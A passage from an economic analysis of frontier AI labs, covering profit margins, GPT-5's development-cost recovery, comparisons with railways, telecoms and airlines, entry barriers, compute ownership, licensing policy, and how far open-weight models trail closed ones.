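Competition may already be reducing Anthropic's profit. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, according to Nolan. Without its $600 million in price cuts and discounts, and with the same sales volume, the margin would have been about 18 percent. That comparison probably overstates the harm from the cuts, because lower prices would have led some customers to buy more.

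Forecasts of the labs' profits also depend on which costs the forecaster includes. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, but after stock-based pay and donations it had an operating loss.

### Did GPT-5 repay its development cost?

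A lab can earn a good margin on serving customers and still not recover the cost of developing the model. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have suggested that models do recover their development costs, even though both companies lose money. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion after serving costs the next year, while the lab spends $4 billion on its successor. The model has made a profit of $1 billion, but the lab reports a loss of $2 billion that year.

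Epoch AI tested this claim on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish results for each model, so the researchers used its revenue from all products over those four months:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |
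| Shortfall | $3 billion |

At that rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. The gross profit also had to cover about $1.7 billion of staff, marketing and office costs, which left OpenAI close to breaking even before any research spending. Paying Microsoft about 20 percent of revenue then pushed the company into a loss.

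The shortfall depends heavily on which research counts as part of GPT-5. Epoch AI included everything OpenAI spent on research between April and August 2025, although some of that research was for other models. It also left out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on.

Serving free users also lowers OpenAI's gross margin. They used 40 to 50 percent of its inference computing in 2025, and without them the margin would have been 60 to 67 percent instead of about 33 percent. But the free service is one of OpenAI's main ways of finding paying customers, so dropping those users would lose it some future revenue.

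Some of the research also keeps its value after GPT-5 is retired. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into later models loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for a single released model. No lab publishes how much of its development spending goes to research that later models can use, but if half of the $5 billion did, GPT-5's own development cost was $2.5 billion, only slightly more than its gross profit.

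OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the press later reported, match the revenue estimate well but suggest that some costs may have been higher than estimated. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference and $15 billion on research that year, which would leave about $10 billion for everything else.

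GPT-5's finances are a less useful guide now that labs are more efficient and earn much more revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic covered all its operating costs, including research on future models, and had $974 million left. Covering that research is a harder test than the one GPT-5 failed, because successors usually cost more than the models they replace. The result shows that a lab can make money in this market, but not that it can do so reliably, since Anthropic didn't repeat it in the third quarter.

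### Railways, telecoms and airlines

The commodity argument also rests on history. Narayanan and Kapur looked at six industries that needed huge investments: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They found that in the first four, the companies that built the capacity kept little of the value it created.

American railways earned an estimated 15 percent a year on their capital through 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Many went bankrupt once there was enough track. This is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's margins will last after the computing shortage ends.

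Telecom companies resemble the owners of data centers more than they resemble the labs. Network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the fiber boom of the late 1990s. Prices then collapsed, and telecom companies lost roughly $2 trillion of market value. Fiber lasts for decades, so the cables remained part of the supply even after their owners failed. AI chips may last only four to six years, so a glut would end sooner, but owners would also have less time to recover their costs.

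A glut of computing could hurt labs that have signed long contracts. If a lab has agreed to pay $2 for the computing behind a million tokens and rents then fall by half, a new competitor can serve the same customers while paying only $1. Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments expose it to this risk.

Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of revenue as net profit. They fly similar planes from the same few manufacturers, and most passengers care mainly about price and schedule. A frontier lab, by contrast, can sometimes sell something that no competitor has, if only for a few months. Labs would be more like airlines if models stopped improving and grew more alike. But they could then spend much less on research, so they could make a profit with lower margins than they need today.

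Of the six industries compared, cloud computing and chip manufacturing stayed profitable. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and TSMC became almost the only maker of the most advanced chips. Because of these two exceptions, the historical record is a serious warning for AI labs but not a prediction. The reasons the other industries did worse are also in dispute. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, argues that regulation kept railways, electricity and telecom companies from collecting more of the value. If he is right, labs that can set their own prices may do better than those industries did.

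### Do labs need $16–32 trillion of revenue?

One possible reply to the commodity argument is that labs could accept thin margins and make up for them with enormous sales. Narayanan and Kapur answer it with a calculation. They assume that AI companies must recover $4–8 trillion of infrastructure spending over five years with a net margin of 5 percent. For the lower figure, annual revenue would have to be:

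$4 trillion ÷ 5 ÷ 0.05 = $16 trillion

The higher figure requires $32 trillion, which they put at a quarter of the world's annual output.

The calculation counts the cost of the equipment twice. Net profit is what remains after depreciation, which already covers the purchase price. Suppose a company spends $100 on equipment that lasts five years and has these results each year:

| Item | Amount |
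|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 |
| Depreciation | $20 |
| Other costs | $18 |
| Net profit | $2 |

If a company spends $100 on equipment, depreciates it by $20 a year, and makes a net profit of $2 on $40 of annual revenue, its net margin is 5 percent. Depreciation doesn't use cash, because the company paid for the equipment at the start, so it collects $22 a year. After five years it has $110, enough to recover the $100. By Narayanan and Kapur's method, it would need $20 of net profit a year, and therefore $400 of annual revenue, ten times as much.

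They call their 5 percent a net margin and compare it with airlines' net margins, which are normally calculated after subtracting the cost of the planes. They would avoid the double count if the 5 percent were instead a margin before depreciation.

Investors want more than $10 of profit over five years on a $100 investment, though. A return of 10 percent a year requires about $26.40 a year, made up of $20 of depreciation and $6.40 of net profit. The revenue needed then depends mostly on the margin:

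| Calculation | Annual revenue per $100 invested | Annual revenue for $4–8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapur, 5% net margin | $400 | $16–32 trillion |
| 10% return, 5% net margin | $128 | $5.1–10.2 trillion |
| 10% return, 15% net margin | $43 | $1.7–3.4 trillion |

The required revenue would be even lower if some of the equipment lasted longer than five years, as buildings and power lines do. The labs also don't have to earn all of this revenue, because hyperscalers own much of the infrastructure and use some of it for their other businesses.

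Even $1.7 trillion is about ten times what customers were spending on generative AI in June 2026. The corrected calculation therefore supports a weaker version of the claim, that recovering the planned investment would require very fast growth even at healthy margins and would be extremely hard at thin ones.

### Who gains when prices fall?

Lower prices move money from labs to their customers and also let customers use AI for work that was previously too expensive. In the example with limited capacity, customers buy 60 million tokens a day at $6 per million. If both labs add enough capacity to bring the price down to $2, customers buy 100 million:

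| Price per million tokens | Customers' benefit | Labs' profit before training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $180 | $240 | $420 |
| $2 | $500 | $0 | $500 |

Customers gain $320 a day, of which $240 comes from the labs and $80 from additional use. The table leaves out the cost of the new data centers. Customers would also eventually lose if the labs could no longer afford to develop better models.

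The best-known estimate of how much consumers benefit from AI is Stanford HAI's figure of $172 billion a year in the United States, based on asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. Competition can raise this benefit by lowering prices, even if AI gets no better. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for an assistant that costs $20 gains $30 a month, and halving the price raises the gain to $40.

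Economists object that people usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and that they may answer surveys like this carelessly if they don't expect to go through with the deal. The question also covers generative AI as a whole, so the $172 billion is a poor guide to what any one lab could charge. A person might want $50 to give up every AI assistant for a month but only $2 to give up ChatGPT, because Claude or Gemini would do most of the same work. If the true benefit were half as large, it would still be $86 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's October run rate.

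Businesses may not gain as automatically as consumers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most of the benefit will go to companies that reorganize their work, because every competitor can buy a capable model. In their example, a tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but officials must justify each decision legally and deal with appeals, and a better model does little to speed that up. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 onward on digitizing hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day completing them.

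How much a better model matters depends on the work. In programming, which makes up about half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share in nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline. Customers who write software still want better models and will probably keep paying extra for them. Those who translate documents seem to need the newest model less, so they are more likely to benefit from cheap ones.

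Companies that reorganize successfully also face competition. Suppose law firms charge $100 to review a contract and spend $90 doing it. One firm rebuilds the process around AI and cuts its cost to $60, including the price of the model. Its profit rises from $10 to $40. If the other firms do the same, competition could push the fee down to about $70, saving clients $30. The first firm would keep its larger profit only if it had something the others couldn't copy, such as a better collection of past contracts.

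## How many organisations can train a leading model?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI probably had the most computing power for developing AI at the end of 2025. Many other developers can train a good model. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Few of them can stay among the leaders, because the research budget needed has grown about as fast as the market that pays for it.

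### What a lab needs

Computing power is the most expensive requirement. A data center that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would cost about $72 billion to build at that price. Labs avoid most of this initial cost by renting data centers.

Training data has become harder to get. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a finding that 79 percent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, and xAI can use posts from X. Other labs can use existing models to generate training text, but that takes more computing power, so a shortage of data also favors labs with plenty of chips.

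Researchers prefer to work where they can run large experiments alongside other experts, so a new lab usually has to hire from the leading labs and pay extra. Universities can't quickly train more researchers, partly because so many potential teachers take jobs in industry. The share of new AI PhDs who did so rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

Labs also need to run many experiments before committing to a large training run. Before ChatGPT came out, labs published most of their methods, but they now keep many of them secret, so a newcomer has to repeat work the leaders have already done. Some of this knowledge is about hardware. Anthropic says in a video for investors that it trains and runs Claude on four families of chips (quoted in Willison, 2026). A lab that can use only one family has fewer suppliers to choose from in a shortage.

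### The final training run and everything before it

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, became famous for training a strong model for $5.6 million. It calculated that figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, so it covers only the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already knows exactly what to do.

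Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that costs grow 2.4-fold a year also covers only final training runs. It is based on 45 models that were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out, and it counts the energy they used and the depreciation of their chips, servers and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now gives a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its estimates that the computation in leading training runs grows fivefold a year and that each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before (5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4).

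The growth rate makes a large difference to the cost within a few years. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. The computing power for a leading model three years later would cost about $1.8 billion at the older growth rate and $5.6 billion at the newer one.

Known runs have been cheaper than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 to put the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. At that rate, the cost has only doubled each year. But labs have published little about their largest models since early 2025, so the most expensive run probably cost more. A reasonable estimate for a leading model's final run in late 2026 is several hundred million to a few billion dollars.

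Total research spending is much larger than the cost of a single training run. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, so a $500 million training run would have been about 3 percent of the total. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

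OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as it did in 2025, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research, not counting salaries. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026. A lab that wants to keep up with these two therefore needs roughly $20 billion a year. A lab willing to stay a few months behind can spend much less, because it can see which ideas worked.

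### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five labs were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column compares this with about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Likely range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
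| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The ranges overlap so much that Google may have been ahead of OpenAI. The world total is also uncertain, because it assumes chips take three months to install. Amazon and Microsoft may have large research efforts of their own, which the table leaves out.

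AI labs mostly use chips that other companies own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share held by Chinese organisations at about 11 percent, measured by power capacity.

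A newcomer therefore has to rent computing power from a small group of owners, most of which are developing competing models. But about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power was outside the five leading labs. A tenth of that would have been enough to match Meta's lab, so in principle there was room for several more competitors.

The share of computing power available to new labs is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. A new lab would then have to outbid them for capacity, whereas today it mostly has to outbid companies with less profitable uses for the chips.

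### How many labs can the market support?

Training a model costs the same whether it has one customer or a million. If two labs each spend $20 billion on research, that is a third of revenue for a lab with $60 billion in sales and all of it for a lab with $20 billion. The same model can also write software, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so a lab can spread the cost over many markets.

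Korinek and Vipra argue that as research costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. They describe this as a growing force toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A growing market can support more labs, and in 2024 they didn't know whether research costs or the market would grow faster.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the labs share a market of $175 billion a year, keep half of their revenue after the cost of serving customers, and each spend $20 billion on research. The market provides $87.5 billion to pay for research, which is enough for four equal labs:

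$87.5 billion ÷ $20 billion ≈ 4.4

Each of the four makes a profit of about $1.9 billion. If a fifth lab of equal size joins them, all five lose $2.5 billion a year.

| Market revenue | Margin before research | Research per lab | Most equal labs that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175 billion | 50% | $20 billion | 4 |
| $350 billion | 50% | $20 billion | 8 |
| $350 billion | 50% | $40 billion | 4 |
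| $175 billion | 50% | $40 billion | 2 |
| $175 billion | 35% | $20 billion | 3 |

If the market doubles, it can support eight labs if research costs stay the same, but the number stays at four if those costs double too. Four is probably too high for today's market, because $175 billion is roughly what customers were spending on all generative AI in June 2026, and application companies and others keep part of it. The labs also differ in size. In the first row, a lab needs $40 billion of revenue, or 23 percent of the market, to break even, so a leader with half the market would leave enough for only two others.

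### Why research spending follows the market

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a growing market may not support more firms. He compared food and drink industries in six countries. In industries that sold nearly identical products, such as salt, the main fixed cost of entry was an efficient factory, so a larger market could support more firms. In other industries, firms could win customers by spending more on advertising. As those markets grew, the leading firms advertised more, which raised the cost of competing with them.

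Research can have the same effect as advertising. Suppose a lab can gain 5 percent of the market by spending another $5 billion on research. In a $175 billion market with a 50 percent margin, the extra customers bring in $4.4 billion of profit before the cost of the research, so the lab would lose money. In a $350 billion market they bring in $8.8 billion, which more than covers the cost. The lab's competitors make the same calculation. If they all spend the extra money, their market shares may end up where they started, but a newcomer now has to spend $5 billion more to match them.

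Recent spending fits this theory. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about fourteenfold over 2024 and 2025, or 3.8-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing power is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. These figures show no sign that the market is growing faster than the cost of competing in it, though the comparison is rough because the spending includes the cost of serving customers as well as research.

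Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), describes an exception. Makers of flowmeters, which measure how fast liquids and gases move through pipes, spent heavily on research, yet the industry had many firms. Different customers needed different kinds of meter, so a company couldn't take over the whole market by improving one kind.

AI has some separate markets of this kind. ElevenLabs has built a sizable business in synthetic voices, although its budget is tiny compared with OpenAI's. Translation customers also switch to new models much less readily than programmers do. Specialized labs can survive where a better general model wins few of their customers, but they could still lose those customers if general models become good enough at their specialty.

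### From revenue to better models

A lab with more revenue can buy more computing power, train a better model and then win more revenue. If research costs $20 billion a year, a lab with $60 billion of annual sales can pay for it with a third of its revenue. A competitor with $10 billion of sales would need at least another $10 billion from investors every year, even if serving its customers cost nothing.

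A new lab would need far more money from investors now than in 2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power that year and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. One wealthy backer could have paid the 2023 bill, but very few could pay the current one, and they would have to keep paying until the new lab had enough customers.

Anthropic's history shows that the leader in revenue and computing power can lose its position. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, and then overtook it in revenue in 2026. Investors provided the money that Anthropic lacked from sales, and the company concentrated on coding, where demand grew fastest.

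Google is another exception. It owns more AI computing power than any other company, and DeepMind was using more than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch AI judged in May that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents. A lab evidently needs a huge amount of computing power to compete, but somewhat more than its rivals have doesn't guarantee a better model.

### When AI does the research

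The advantage could become harder to overcome if labs use their models to build the next ones, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with a better internal model makes faster progress on the next model, and its lead grows unless further progress becomes too difficult too quickly.

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. Each new model makes its developer's research 50 percent faster, and each generation requires the same amount of work:

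| Generation | Time needed | Three-month lead, as share of a generation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 25% |
| Second | 8 months | 38% |
| Third | 5.3 months | 56% |

The second lab goes through the same steps, always three months after the leader. But three months brings more progress with each generation, so customers see a growing difference in quality. If each generation also takes 50 percent more work than the last, every generation takes 12 months and the leader's advantage stays the same. The second lab can catch up if it can buy the leader's newest model and use it for its own research.

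According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach the stage where agents build and train models themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this future stage "closing the loop" and describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to giving agents hours of work, which the agents can pass on to other agents.

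That claim deserves some caution, because companies list many possible dangers in a prospectus, and this one also helps Anthropic justify its research budget to investors. But the reasoning is sound, because if one leading lab makes its research much faster, the others have to do the same or fall behind, even if they think it unwise.

Forecasts vary on when a model will fully train its successor. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more skeptical, and argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that matching human abilities will require new ideas as well as better code. The disagreement matters less for competition between labs, because a model that only helps people write code and run experiments still gives its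 owner an advantage if it does so better than the models competitors can use.

So far the evidence that leads are growing is weak. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, slightly further than in October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But more developers now offer the best performance available at some price point than did three years ago. If the feedback were already strong, that number would probably be falling.

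### How entrants have done

xAI is the best evidence that a company with enough money can enter quickly. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a popular ranking 17 months later. By mid-2026, its Grok 4 still had the largest known training run of any model, according to Epoch AI. Korinek and Vipra took its rise as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

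xAI did much worse as a business, with revenue far below the cost of research at this level. SpaceX bought it in early 2026 and then rented all of xAI's first large data center, Colossus 1, and part of its second, Colossus 2, to Anthropic, one of the leading labs xAI had built them to compete with. But Colossus 2 has grown into the largest known AI data center, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so SpaceX has the equipment to try again to compete.

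Meta's experience suggests that a lack of money isn't the only barrier to training a leading model. Meta has the chips and can fund research from advertising, and in late 2025 it offered enormous pay packages to attract leading researchers. It also had to share its chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up, although one year is a short time to judge such a large effort.

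Mistral, a French lab, has had far less to spend than OpenAI. It announced in September 2025 that it had raised €1.7 billion, or about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent more than twice that on research in the four months before it released GPT-5. Mistral has survived but has not become a leader. The OECD notes that nearly all leading models come from the United States or China.

DeepSeek and other Chinese labs have stayed closer to the leaders with limited resources. They show that a skilled follower can train a strong model cheaply once others have shown what is possible. Turning such models into a large business has been harder. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

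Several younger labs gave up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's cofounders and most of its staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think these labs had realized the market could support only a few competitors. Safe Superintelligence is still independent. Its investors evidently believe there is room for another lab, but the company has not yet tested this with customers.

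The record fits the entry calculation fairly well. Since 2023, new labs have repeatedly built good models, but none has come close to 23 percent of the market. Those still competing for the lead rely on a rich parent company or on investors willing to wait. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the newest lab to have built a business large enough to cover its research, which it did in one quarter of 2026.

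### Would licensing and pacing protect the leaders?

Governments can also affect how many labs compete. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group at the government's request. The executive order rules out a license requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

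Waiting for approval to release a model is easier for an established lab, which can keep selling its older models. A new lab with $500 million and no sales has to pay its staff and rent its chips while it waits. A 30-day review can also help the leading lab, because its researchers can presumably keep using the new model to develop the next one while competitors can't yet buy access to it.

An order to withdraw a model has the opposite effect, because it takes revenue from the lab and sends customers to its competitors. Anthropic lost the use of its best products for 19 days, a long time in a market where a leading model stays ahead for only a few months. But if officials can issue such orders without clear rules, investors may become less willing to back a new lab, especially one without lawyers and contacts in Washington.

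Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more formal system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and the government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would have labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

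Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If testing and reporting cost $100 million a year, they would add 0.5 percent to a $20 billion research budget and 20 percent to a $500 million one. Exempting small developers would avoid most of this problem, but a new lab would still face the cost just as it came close to the leaders.

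The criticism applies less to the waiting period, since it would slow the labs that benefit most from AI-driven research. How much it helped competitors would depend on how a "much stronger" model is defined. In the earlier example, if both labs must wait whenever they improve on their own previous model, the leader stays three months ahead. If only a model stronger than any existing one triggers the wait, the leader stops for up to 90 days while the second lab keeps working, and the lead almost disappears.

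| Rule | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|
| Same testing and reporting for every developer | Favors existing labs |
| Government review before release, with internal use allowed | Favors the leader |
| Order to withdraw a particular model | Slows that lab and helps its competitors |
| Wait before using a record-breaking model for research | Slows the leader |
| Only approved companies may train large models | Favors existing labs |
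| Sharing research results and giving outsiders early access to the best models | Helps new labs |

Korinek and Vipra suggest the measures in the last row as ways to weaken the feedback loop, but warn that these measures could spread dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's behaviour doesn't show whether its motives are selfish. By Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, the company will unilaterally accept evaluators on the inside but wants other limits to apply to the whole industry. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it supports a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries stop under the same conditions. A company that wanted to protect its lead would ask for this, but so would one that wanted to slow down and feared that less careful competitors would overtake it.

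## Do open-weight models spread the ability to build AI?

Open-weight models let thousands of companies run and modify AI that they could not afford to train. They have done much less to increase the number of organisations that can train a leading model. In most 2026 evaluations, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. Most of these open-weight models came from a few Chinese labs that may not be able to keep releasing them for free.

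### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

People who say that open models democratize AI can mean four different things:

| Meaning | What it takes | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | An account, or enough chips to run a model | Many companies can offer the same model |
| Adapting AI | The weights, good examples and some computing power | Anyone with those three things can retrain a model |
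| Training AI from scratch | Data, researchers and a great deal of computing power | Very little |
| Deciding how AI develops | A say in what labs build and release | Users can keep or change old models but don't choose the next ones |

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, but none of them can download its model, retrain it or choose what OpenAI builds next.

### What comes with a downloaded model

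A hospital that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and process patients' records without sending them to the developer. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and this kind of control among the main reasons companies adopt open models.

Owners can also train the model further on their own examples (fine-tuning). Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, reported in June 2026 that it had fine-tuned a Chinese model for six document-analysis tasks. Its version scored 84.7 percent. The leading closed models scored below 80 percent, even with prompts from Bridgewater's experts, and cost about 14 times as much to run. This shows that a company with good examples can sometimes beat a frontier lab in the company's own specialty, though six tasks at one firm can't show how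 often.

Any company with enough chips can sell access to a downloaded model. If one host raises its price, customers can move to another and keep the same model. Several cloud companies also sell access to Claude, but only on terms that Anthropic has accepted.

Running the largest open models privately is expensive. Tunguz (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Wing VC, so a company would need 35 chips just to hold the model. Most users therefore rent access from a host, as they would with a closed model.

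An open-weight download usually leaves out the training data, and it never includes the researchers or the computing power used to build the model. A company with a copy of Kimi K3 can train it further on insurance law, but it can't repeat Moonshot's training run or make the next Kimi.

Releasing weights also takes some decisions away from governments and developers. The Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled access to them. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if it turns out to be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

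### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap is an average for January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient because the open model only has to beat the older one in 5 percent of statistical resamples. If the open model must score higher, the gap grows to six months.

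Kimi K2.6 is an example of why the two answers differ. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the error range on its score was about 148 to 159, so it might have been as good as models much newer than those two.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier. These are some of its results:

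| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Combined rating | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

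An extra 200 points on the combined rating triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. The three models score nearly the same on science questions, so a comparison based only on that test would miss most of the difference.

The gap between open and closed models depends on the test, even for a single open model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it to GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, on a public index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber tasks and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

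| Evaluation | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Public index, by yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| General index, by Epoch AI | Best available, January–May | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber tasks, by AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| All subjects, by CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Cyber tasks, by Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| All subjects, by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |

When models are improving quickly, measuring the gap between them in months can make the difference in quality look small. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the public index, while Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model, scored 60. Kimi K3 later reached 57, against 61 for Claude Opus 5, according to NeuronFeed. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests longer tasks that an agent carries out on a computer. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent and the best open model scored 67.9 percent (Carey, *Mozilla Report*).

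All these comparisons also leave out models that the closed labs haven't released, so the gap in the ability to build models is probably larger than the gap between released products.

### Why makers' scores differ from outside tests

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's results suggested that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference doesn't mean that DeepSeek published false scores, since CAISI reran the GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result.

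Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Suppose a new model ties with a competitor on five tests and trails it by 20 points on five others. A report on the first five shows a tie, while a report on all ten shows an average gap of 10 points. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them use questions that aren't public.

Developers can also train for well-known tests, or accidentally include the answers in their training data. Either would raise a model's score more than it improved the model's everyday work. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Closed labs can train for public tests too, but the larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that open developers gain more from doing so.

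Outside testers' choices also affect scores. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits. CAISI is also an American agency evaluating a Chinese competitor, and outsiders can't repeat some of its tests. Still, the 17-benchmark study found a similar gap on private tests, so CAISI's eight-month estimate is believable for work that a model hasn't been trained on.

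### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A lab sends a stronger model many problems, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The lab needs only an account with the stronger model's developer, not the model's weights. The answers also show how to work through a problem, and copying a method is much easier than discovering it.

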